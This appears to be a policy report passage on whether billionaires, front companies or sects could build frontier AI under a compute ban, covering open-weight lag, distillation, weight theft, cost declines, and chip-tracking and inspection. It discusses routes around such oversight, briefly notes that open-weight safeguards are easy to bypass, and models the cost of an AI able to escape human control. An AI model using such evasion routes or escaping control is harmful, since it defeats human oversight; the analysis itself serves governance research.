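Downloading an open-weight model is free, so the main cost is the chips to run it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes the largest such model as of July 2026, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, which has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, which would have cost about $1.1 million in 2025. Smaller models need much less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year.

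The largest open-weight models are closer to the frontier than that. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which no model had been significantly better. The average lag was four months. It would be six months if the open-weight model had to score higher than the older model rather than statistically tie with it. The average from 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so open-weight models have kept pace with the frontier without catching up.

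Other measurements give similar results. In late April 2026, the two best open-weight models scored 54 on the Intelligence Index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 60 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (*Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the same firm's data to calculate a lag of 3.4 months in June.

A model a few months behind the frontier can still be much less capable. In June the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on a newer version of the index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60. Frontier models are also improving faster than they used to, with the best score on Epoch AI's own index rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

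The true gap is probably larger than these figures show. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores. The leading companies also don't release some of their strongest models, so outsiders can't include them in comparisons.

The best evidence on dangerous abilities concerns hacking. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. In October, Epoch AI put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't mean the gap grew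 again over the summer.

CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, reached a similar conclusion. It rated GLM-5.2 about level in overall ability with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with. That matters for ordinary users but hardly at all for a determined builder. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out that safeguards on open-weight models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access. How often a model refuses is also weak evidence of how useful its answers would be to someone making a biological weapon.

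A private builder could also make a downloaded open-weight model more capable without paying for pre-training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's August announcement of the model: "Scaling post-training is all we did". GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, yet it became the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index two months after GLM-5.2 appeared. The builder would still need good training data and people who knew how to use it, which Z.ai had and most violent groups would lack.

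### Copying a stronger model's answers

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can supply some of that data. The technique is common and legitimate. Companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but they object when a competitor distills their models without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. Anthropic said the three had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, more than 13 million of these came from MiniMax, which wanted examples of coding and tool use. Moonshot accounted for about 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

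At ordinary prices, this would be a very cheap way to get training data. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens each, at $20 per million tokens, they would total 26 billion tokens and cost $520,000. Exchanges ten times as long would cost about $5 million, which is still small compared with the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in the year to September 2025.

But 26 billion tokens is less than a thousandth of the 32 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. Distillation on this scale can replace part of post-training, but not pre-training. A private builder would still need a base model, so the cheap way to use distillation is to start with an open-weight model and train it on a stronger model's answers.

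It is hard to tell how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from distillation. The number of exchanges each company collected doesn't explain which had the better model. MiniMax collected nearly 90 times as many as DeepSeek, but Artificial Analysis's April list of the three leading open-weight models included one from DeepSeek and none from MiniMax.

That comparison has weaknesses. Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected with its own models, and DeepSeek may have trained on output from other companies' models as well. A small set of well-chosen examples may improve a model more than a large set of routine ones. Anthropic also competes with these companies and benefits if people think they succeeded by copying.

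Training estimates show that followers can use far less compute than frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. DeepSeek's V3.2, released five months later, scored within a point of Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index but took about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or roughly 1/120 as much. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and public tests may overstate V3.2's ability. Distillation could explain the difference in compute, but so could better data and methods, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently.

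All three companies that Anthropic accused already had experienced researchers and plenty of chips, so their success is weak evidence that a cult or a beginner could do the same. A distilled model also tends to be worse than the one it learned from, at least outside the tasks in its training examples, so a builder who relied on distillation would probably never overtake the leaders.

### Stealing the weights

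A thief could get a current frontier model, or even one better than any the public can use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published training data include an internal model further ahead than GPT-6.2. The thief would have the result of all the developer's work without paying for the experiments. They would still need chips to run the model, but probably a few dozen rather than a hundred thousand.

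*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American think tank RAND, sorts possible thieves into five classes by their resources. The first is amateurs with about $1,000 to spend. The second is professional hackers working alone or in small groups, and the third is criminal syndicates and company insiders. The fourth is ordinary operations by states with strong hacking abilities. The fifth is the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, which could involve a thousand people and a billion dollars.

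RAND thought a company with strict enough protection could probably stop criminals and insiders. It did not think any company could yet reliably stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, because some of the necessary defences did not exist. Companies have had more than two years to improve their security since then, but AI has also become much better at hacking.

A billionaire could match the budget of RAND's top class of attacker but would lack an intelligence agency's staff, experience and legal protection. Private builders therefore mostly belong in the same group as criminals and insiders, whom a careful company can hope to stop. Insiders are the greater worry, because an employee willing to act alone might become convinced that taking the model was right, much as Ellsberg did about leaking the Pentagon Papers, and would already have passed the company's background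 checks.

Stealing a model's weights would not give the thief the skills used to produce them. The thief could run and adapt the model, but would be no better at training a more capable one, except for whatever help the stolen model gave.

### Waiting for the price to fall

Someone patient enough can wait for training costs to fall, rather than steal a model or depend on other people's. Training a program to classify the pictures in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). That is a 200-fold fall in four years, or nearly fourfold a year. The cost of training language models has fallen similarly. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a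 tenth of the price.

Pilz and colleagues explain the fall with a short formula:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money spent on training compute. The function *f*ₕ gives the number of computing operations that money buys, which grows as chips get cheaper. The function *f*ₐ gives the model performance, *p*, that those operations produce, which rises as researchers find better training methods. The formula assumes that the developer has enough data and knows how to use the chips.

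When either function improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given sum also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. The richest developers benefit from the performance effect too, so they usually reach new abilities first and stay ahead while older abilities spread.

If the cost of reaching a given ability fell to a third each year, an ability that costs $1 billion today would cost $333 million after one year, $111 million after two, $37 million after three, about $12 million after four and about $4 million after five. Aum's sarin factory cost nearly $70 million in 2026 dollars, so a cult with a similar budget would have to wait about two and a half years. After four years, a company that kept spending $1 billion would have a model that would have cost $81 billion at the start.

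Leaders can lose this advantage if performance reaches a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which were already more than 99% accurate in the early 2000s. The best developers had almost no room to improve, so others could catch up.

A ban on frontier training would impose a ceiling of this kind, but only on developers who obeyed it. A private builder who ignored it would still gain from both effects. If a frontier effort cost $10 billion when the ban began and costs kept falling threefold a year, someone with $1 billion could match it after about two years and could eventually move ahead of everyone.

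### How fast will the price fall?

The answer depends heavily on how fast costs fall each year, and researchers disagree about the rate. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold a year, which doesn't include changes in the price of each operation. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, or risen 1.4-fold a year. If both trends continue, costs will fall about 4.2-fold a year.

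A recent experiment suggests a slower fall. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of the best public training recipe and the best public data from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Over the six years, better data made training about 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

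Everything Patel and Han tested was public, so a private builder could have used it. But their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the 10^26 FLOP run that costs about $225 million. Some methods help much more in large runs than in small ones, so the experiment may understate progress at the frontier.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate how the gain from an algorithm can depend on scale. Its example is "mixture of experts", a design in which a model uses only some of its weights for each word. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A company that adopts it and then builds much larger models will measure a large gain, part of which comes from its bigger budget.

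This is a problem for a private builder who hopes to match an old frontier model with ever smaller training runs, because methods that work best at large scale help less as runs shrink. If the compute needed fell threefold every year for ten years, it would fall about 59,000-fold in total, and today's methods would probably not work as well in a run that small.

The problem may be modest over shorter periods. Davidson thinks AI companies measure their progress every few months, which leaves little time for growing budgets to inflate the results. In another invented example, new methods look about three times as efficient as the old ones, but are only 2.5 times as efficient if the size of the run stays the same. At the lower rate, a $1 billion ability would cost about $10 million after five years instead of $4 million. Davidson is asking whether AI could improve itself rapidly on a fixed number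 of chips. A private builder whose runs were getting smaller would benefit somewhat less from the new methods.

The table applies different rates to an ability that costs $1 billion today. The last column shows how long someone with $1 billion would have to wait to match a $10 billion effort.

| Yearly fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Cost after four years | Cost after five years | Wait to match a $10 billion effort |
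|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | Cheaper chips only | $250 million | $177 million | 6.6 years |
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han's small models | $80 million | $42 million | 3.6 years |
| 3-fold | The estimate used by Scher and colleagues | $12 million | $4 million | 2.1 years |
| 4.2-fold | The same estimate, with cheaper chips | $3 million | $0.7 million | 1.6 years |
| 10-fold | Industry rumours that Davidson mentions | $100,000 | $10,000 | 1 year |

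The highest rate is too uncertain to plan around, and at the low prices it implies, staff and experiments would cost more than the training run. The lowest rate is useful because it shows what would happen if a ban stopped all research on training methods but chips kept getting cheaper. Even then, the cost would fall by three-quarters in four years.

### Has progress suddenly become faster?

New data from OpenAI suggest that the past may be a poor guide. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist released figures on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The figures cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on text from OpenAI's own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes pre-training loss as a basis for shared safety limits.

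In METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Because the measure is a logarithm, this means the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text used to shrink by about 2% a year and now shrinks by about 14%.

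If better methods caused the whole drop in loss, the cost of a fixed ability could now be falling much faster than threefold a year. But loss also falls when a company uses more chips, which doesn't help a builder who has few. The loss figures alone don't show how much of the drop came from each.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed for about two years to make its pre-training runs larger. When the company solved its problems in early 2026, gw argues, two years of ordinary research and a large stock of unused computing power took effect together. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the slope since February. That average is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate and about a third of the recent one.

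The data also have technical problems. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an accident of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, because OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text. The figures also may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens.

Loss also misses a large part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own falling loss curve in December and pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that, in OpenAI's figures, the base models behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss. The two models came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so nearly all of the improvement must have come after pre-training.

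This history is a stronger reason to worry about private builders than the recent jump is. It means that good enough post-training could have brought a base model of 2023 quality close to the frontier of late 2025. Anyone can now download a better base model than GPT-4's. But the newest gains come from pre-training again, where having more chips helps most. If that continues, the leaders should find it easier to stay ahead of builders who adapt old models.

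Outsiders also get new methods late. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to keep some advances to themselves, so a private builder's costs should fall some time after OpenAI's do.

### When is an old frontier dangerous enough?

A group that wants help with a biological or chemical weapon needs a model with a fixed level of ability, and that level does not rise as frontier models improve. GLM-5.2 matches the general ability of a leading model from the end of 2025. By then, several developers had added safeguards against helping novices with such weapons, but anyone can run GLM-5.2 without those safeguards. This does not prove that GLM-5.2 could give a novice real help, since a model can match another overall and still be worse at biology. If it could, the group would not have to train a model.

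Hacking is different because defenders can use AI too. An old model is dangerous if it can find weaknesses that nobody has fixed. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The model did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. It did not have to be better than the model that found the original faults, because the published fixes pointed to those faults.

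Having the newest model matters most in competition for money or power. Pilz and colleagues note that in contests such as financial trading, a developer with a slightly better model may take most of the profit. A private builder using last year's AI would probably fail to dominate a market.

The risk of losing control of an AI system depends on how close the leading developers were to a dangerous model when they stopped. If their most advanced models were still safe in this respect, a builder who reproduced one would have a safe system too. To get a dangerous one, the builder would have to make a model that nobody had made before, so downloading or stealing an existing model would not be enough.

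The delay from a ban depends on how close developers already were to a dangerous model. Suppose the frontier effort cost $10 billion when the ban began, and a model that could escape human control would have cost 30 times as much, or $300 billion. If costs fell by two-thirds each year, that model would cost $10 billion after about three years and $1 billion after about five. At Patel and Han's rate, it would take about five years to reach $10 billion and nine to reach $1 billion. If the leading developers had been very close to such a model when they stopped, the ban would cause almost no delay, and a good team might be able to build one by improving a stolen model.

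Nobody knows where that line is, so nobody can work out the real margin. A government that wanted protection from private builders would have reason to stop the large laboratories earlier than if those laboratories were the only danger.

### Can newer models protect people from older ones?

The delay before an ability spreads gives defenders time. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their newest models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, defenders have about half a year. According to The Decoder, AISI has warned that the gap is shrinking, which leaves defenders less time to prepare.

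Finding a fault early helps only if people install the fix. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement over whether defenders can move quickly enough. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Papadatos, who opposes releasing models with dangerous abilities, calls this overstated and says hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can.

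Both can be right about different victims. A technology company with its own engineers can use an open-weight model to protect itself the day the model comes out. A hospital with old equipment may take longer than six months to install a fix, in which case the delay would not help it. The Firefox result makes the problem worse, because publishing a fix shows attackers where the fault was.

Pilz and colleagues expect defence to be much harder in biology, where an attacker may keep the advantage even against defenders with better models. A better model might design a vaccine sooner than a weaker one could help someone make the pathogen, but defenders would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions of people.

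A ban would weaken one of these defences and strengthen another. Companies that obeyed it would stop making better models for defenders, so a private builder who kept working could eventually have the stronger AI. But a builder who had to wait for prices to fall might take several years to get there, and in that time defenders could use existing models to fix a lot of old software, including the hospital's. In biology, the extra years would help only if governments used them to build vaccine factories and systems that detect outbreaks early.

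## Would a restraint regime stop or catch a private builder?

If a private builder needs several years to catch up with the frontier, the authorities have that long to find the project. At the end of 2026 they have little reason to look, because training a frontier model is legal.

### What the law asks of a rich founder

The European Union's AI Act sets duties according to the compute used to train a model. The EU's AI Office counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language or turn text into images or video, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission can also put smaller models in this class, depending on their performance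 and use, according to the accounting firm EY (2025).

A founder would therefore have to report a 10^26 FLOP run, but could go ahead with it. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A founder with no customers has no turnover, so the fine could be at most €15 million, which is small compared with the $225 million the run might cost. The Act applies to models that reach the European market, so someone who trained one elsewhere for private use could mostly ignore it.

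California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to report serious safety incidents to the state. Heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers whose revenue, combined with that of companies under the same control, exceeded $500 million the year before. Musk easily meets that test, but someone who had sold a business and was living on the proceeds would not, however much they spent on chips.

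These laws depend heavily on developers' honesty. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own compute, and that none has an independent technical way to check the figures.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Its six signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They promised internal controls and monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord places no obligations on a founder who didn't sign it. Board oversight would also be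 a weak check on someone who controls the board, as Musk does at SpaceX.

The American chip rule that took effect on 19 November is mainly about China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. They also need one for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on. BIS (2026), which issued the rule, says it should stop people from using remote access to get round older limits on chip shipments.

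This rule would make it harder for a Chinese founder such as Liang to rent computing power abroad, but an American founder could still buy any number of chips at home. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt even in the five added countries, although the exporter has to report the sale. Because the rule depends on where a customer is based, it would not stop an American with dangerous plans.

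### A ban set far below the frontier

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed proposal for a ban so far. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that prohibited any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to hand over its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

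The proposal would also require anyone with a chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to register it and keep it in a facility that inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are and go on running existing models.

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is a hundredth of the compute used in the $225 million run and about a five-hundredth of what xAI is thought to have used for Grok 4. Training DeepSeek's V3 took more than three times the limit. A run at the limit would cost about $2.25 million, so a ban at this level would have to stop millionaires as well as billionaires.

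Scher and colleagues set the limit low mainly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute, which inspectors can measure. Training methods also improve, so the same amount of compute produces a better model each year, and a limit just below the danger level would soon be too high.

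A stricter limit, 10^23 FLOP, applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and developers had published the weights of many of them. A government can't take back published weights, but it can try to stop people from improving those models much. The limit matters for private builders because an open-weight model is their cheapest starting point.

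The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 does about 10^15 useful operations per second, which is half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic and four times the rate used in the $225 million estimate. At that rate, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. Few individuals own that many, so hobbyists would rarely break the rule by accident.

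The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take under the same assumption, and when the authorities are supposed to have found them.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 4 months | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Day 100 |
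| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadline falls at about the time the owner could first have broken the limit. The draft treaty gives countries only 120 days to register everything. The longer schedule seems more realistic because small clusters are much harder to find.

### How investigators would look

Investigators could start by comparing chip designers' and server manufacturers' sales records from the past few years with the clusters that people have declared. Under the proposal, inspectors would also follow every new AI chip from the factory to the building where it is installed. A private builder who bought directly from a manufacturer would appear in the sales records, but one who bought second-hand might not, because the records show only the original buyer.

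Electricity use reveals the largest sites. One H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can photograph the power lines that supply such a site, and infrared cameras can detect its heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Sixteen chips use about as much power as 16 homes, too little to notice from space.

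Power use also can't show what a computer is doing. Ansari notes that weather and climate models, simulations of molecules and financial calculations can look similar to AI training, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate. High power use is therefore a reason to inspect a building but weak evidence of a crime.

Financial investigators could look for payments for chips, rented computing and specialist staff. This should work better against a private builder than against a government, which can hide the spending in a military budget. A billionaire has to sell shares, borrow or move cash, and banks and tax offices see much of that.

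Companies that rent out chips already record how many each customer uses and for how long. They could also check who really owns a customer's business and what it wants the chips for. The United States had rules of this kind under a 2023 executive order, which required reports about clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025. According to Ansari, the order showed that such reporting is workable, though nobody tested it against customers trying to deceive their suppliers.

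Software can help suppliers pick out suspicious customers. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But illegal training would be rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 computing jobs were illegal and the software wrongly flagged 5% of the legal ones. Inspectors would have to examine about 500 legal jobs to find the ten illegal ones. That is manageable if each check takes an hour, but not if each one requires sending a team to another country.

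An inspection can settle whether a suspected site is a data centre, since that is obvious from the inside. The proposal includes "challenge inspections", which would require a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours. The United States and China would both have to agree to each inspection, and no country would face more than 20 a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar provision that nobody has ever used. For private projects, ordinary police with a search warrant would probably matter more.

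Police could also run sting operations, posing as chip sellers or as researchers looking for illegal work. Scher and colleagues think these would be useful mainly against private groups, because running them in another country would cause diplomatic trouble.

Informants may be the greatest threat to a project with a large staff. In a later paper, Scher says whistleblowers and intelligence work are probably the most effective ways to find secret projects. He suggests copying the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If a government seized $3 billion of illegal chips and paid a similar share of their value, the informant would receive between $300 million and $900 million, far more than an engineer would get from an outlaw who paid each one $10 million.

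But informants may not come forward. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as only somewhat useful to a government looking for clusters inside its own borders, whatever their size. True believers may also care little about a reward.

### A billionaire, a company front and a sect

A billionaire who already owned a large data centre when a ban began could not hide it. Inspectors could be there on the first day, so the outcome would depend on whether the government was willing to cut off the power, seize the chips or arrest the owner. It would have to act quickly, because 100,000 chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 12 days on the optimistic assumption and 47 days on the more cautious one. A court case about the owner's property rights could easily last longer. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could take the chips and pay compensation, as it does when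 it takes land for a road.

The same billionaire would find it much harder to start from nothing. New chips would go only to registered sites, and buying 100,000 old ones would involve many sellers, any of whom could reveal the purchase. Famous people also attract journalists. A less prominent billionaire with cash might do better, but would still need a building, a power supply and a staff.

A company front has a better chance because it can own chips openly. The proposal allows businesses to run existing models and to build specialised AI for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, in some cases above 10^24 FLOP. But an AI front would face closer checks than Aum's front companies did, because inspectors would look at how it used its chips as well as who bought them.

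Those checks could take several forms. MIRI's *Summary* describes keeping logs of what each chip does and repeating some of the work on trusted machines to check the logs. Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, since large training runs need much faster connections than running a finished model does. Scher proposes using AI to read a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect the company's trade secrets. The AI could miss violations, and inspectors would need to be sure that the company had shown it all the code.

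A front company is therefore most dangerous when inspectors are overworked or the rules are vague. It also has to mislead its own staff, because an engineer hired to build a medical model would probably notice if the company was training something much more general.

A sect could avoid most of this by staying small. It could legally own up to 16 H100s, run open-weight models on them and train small models of its own, and nobody would have a reason to inspect it. But it would need two years to train a model with even 10^24 FLOP, and that model would be far behind those it could have downloaded for free.

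A sect as rich as Aum is harder to judge. The cult's sarin factory cost nearly $70 million in today's money, which would have bought about 2,200 H100s at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues don't know whether investigators would succeed against a cluster in that size range. On their assumptions, the cluster could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about a year and a half, if the sect had people who could manage the run.

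Making poison gas was legal in Japan at the time, so police could not search Aum's compound for that alone. A registration rule would remove that obstacle for AI, since having 2,200 undeclared chips would be illegal whatever the owner wanted them for. Police would still need a reason to look in the right building, but they wouldn't have to understand a sect's beliefs or prove what it was training.

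### Chips that people already own

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from untracked AI chips depends on how many exist, not on their share of the world's total. They are replying to critics of chip tracking, who question whether it is worth finding the millions of chips already in use when new ones will soon outnumber them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China alone. If investigators found 99% of a million smuggled chips, a builder who had collected the remaining 10,000 could still complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about four months.

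That proviso is important because most smuggled chips probably belong to companies that use them every day, and a private builder would have to buy them from many different owners. Governments could buy them first. The proposal includes payments for owners who hand over their chips, even broken ones, which someone might otherwise repair. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so the hidden stock should shrink if no new ones are added, though High-Flyer's old A100s showed that this could take a long time.

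Spreading hardware over many sites weakens any limit based on cluster size. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes counting memory as well as computing speed, so that a cluster would have to be registered if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that this would nearly double the cost of evading the rule. The proposal would also rely on rounding up existing chips early, on inspections and on informants among the technicians who maintained the sites. The estimates come from a simulation that extends published experiments to larger scales than anyone has tried, so they could be too high or too low.

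Better chips might eventually make tracking easier. A chip can estimate its own location by measuring how long messages take to reach several distant computers. Another proposed kind of chip would count its own operations and stop at a limit. Ansari reports an estimate that these counting chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. A ban that began in 2027 would therefore depend on human inspectors until at least 2032. Security that a state's engineers could defeat might still stop a sect, so the chips would probably prevent private builders from cheating before they prevented governments from doing so.

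### Countries outside the agreement

A rich builder could move to a country that had not signed. MIRI accepts that this is a serious problem, because a single project anywhere could undo everyone else's restraint. It proposes keeping chips out of such countries. Most of the designs, factories and machines needed to make chips are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so a coalition of those countries and China could cut off almost all new supplies.

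This would not remove chips already there. A coalition would have to recruit every country with many chips, and MIRI suggests rewarding countries with access to shared computing and threatening them with trade sanctions. A country with few chips would be a poor haven even if its government welcomed the builder.

The rules would also forbid citizens of member states to fund, teach or work for a banned project anywhere in the world, and those who did would risk arrest. Former AI researchers could get paid positions in safer fields, so that they would be less tempted to join such a project. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre gave its weapons scientists peaceful work for the same reason. A billionaire could still offer more money, but a researcher who accepted might never be able to return home without risking arrest.

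If a project went ahead anyway, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers and finally seize or destroy them. MIRI gives North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries deal with states that pursue forbidden weapons. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, but it is a state with an army, and it could spend decades on the work. A private builder in a small country would have far less protection, and the host government might decide that keeping the project was not worth a confrontation with both the United States and China.

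A haven in a country inside the coalition would be more awkward to deal with. The coalition could order a challenge inspection only if the United States and China both agreed, and a founder with powerful friends in either government might persuade it to refuse. Each country could still investigate with its own intelligence services and act alone, but attacking a data centre in the other's territory would be extremely dangerous.

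### Restrictions on research

Better training methods would undermine limits on chips, so the ban that Scher and colleagues propose also covers research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. Work on narrow uses such as drug discovery could continue. For approved training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could use only methods on an official list, so a new method discovered in secret would be hard to use on a legal cluster.

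The ban is much harder to check than the limits on hardware, because the evidence may be an idea or a few lines of code. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including interviews with researchers, review of papers before publication, auditors inside companies, and lie detectors. He warns that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable for screening. Many methods apply only to laboratories and chips that the authorities already know about.

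Scher considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established AI companies, and poorly funded, often ideological researchers. He expects the third group to advance slowly, if at all, unless they find an entirely new approach, but this is a working assumption that he doesn't test.

None of the three is a billionaire acting alone. Such a person could have an activist's convictions and also the money to test ideas on a large scale, which the poorer researchers lack. Scher's forecast is therefore reassuring about most sects and movements, but it has little bearing on a founder who kept several thousand chips.

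It is also risky to assume that nobody will find a new approach. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That equaled nearly two years of ordinary progress at once. A small group might find something similar without anyone noticing, because experiments on a few chips attract no attention.

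AI agents that can do research would make this worse. Scher notes that secret projects currently need both experts and chips, but would need only chips once AI could replace the experts. The authorities would then lose their best sources, since there would be few engineers to interview and few employees to inform on their leader. Scher suggests preventing the development and spread of such agents, or allowing chips to run only approved models. Both measures would work best if a ban began before somebody published the weights of a capable research agent.

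### How much surveillance would it take?

Governments could misuse a system that tracks chips, researchers and research. Scher acknowledges that some of the methods could help a government repress its opponents, suppress legitimate science or spy on people too widely. Researchers might have to work on monitored computers in secure offices without their own phones. An authoritarian government could easily call a critic's work "restricted research".

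The number of people a regime would have to watch depends on where it sets the limits. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading companies at about 5,000, and cite one laboratory head who would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. Watching a few thousand specialists would intrude on them but on almost no one else. But tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and watching all of them would require surveillance on a scale that would change society.

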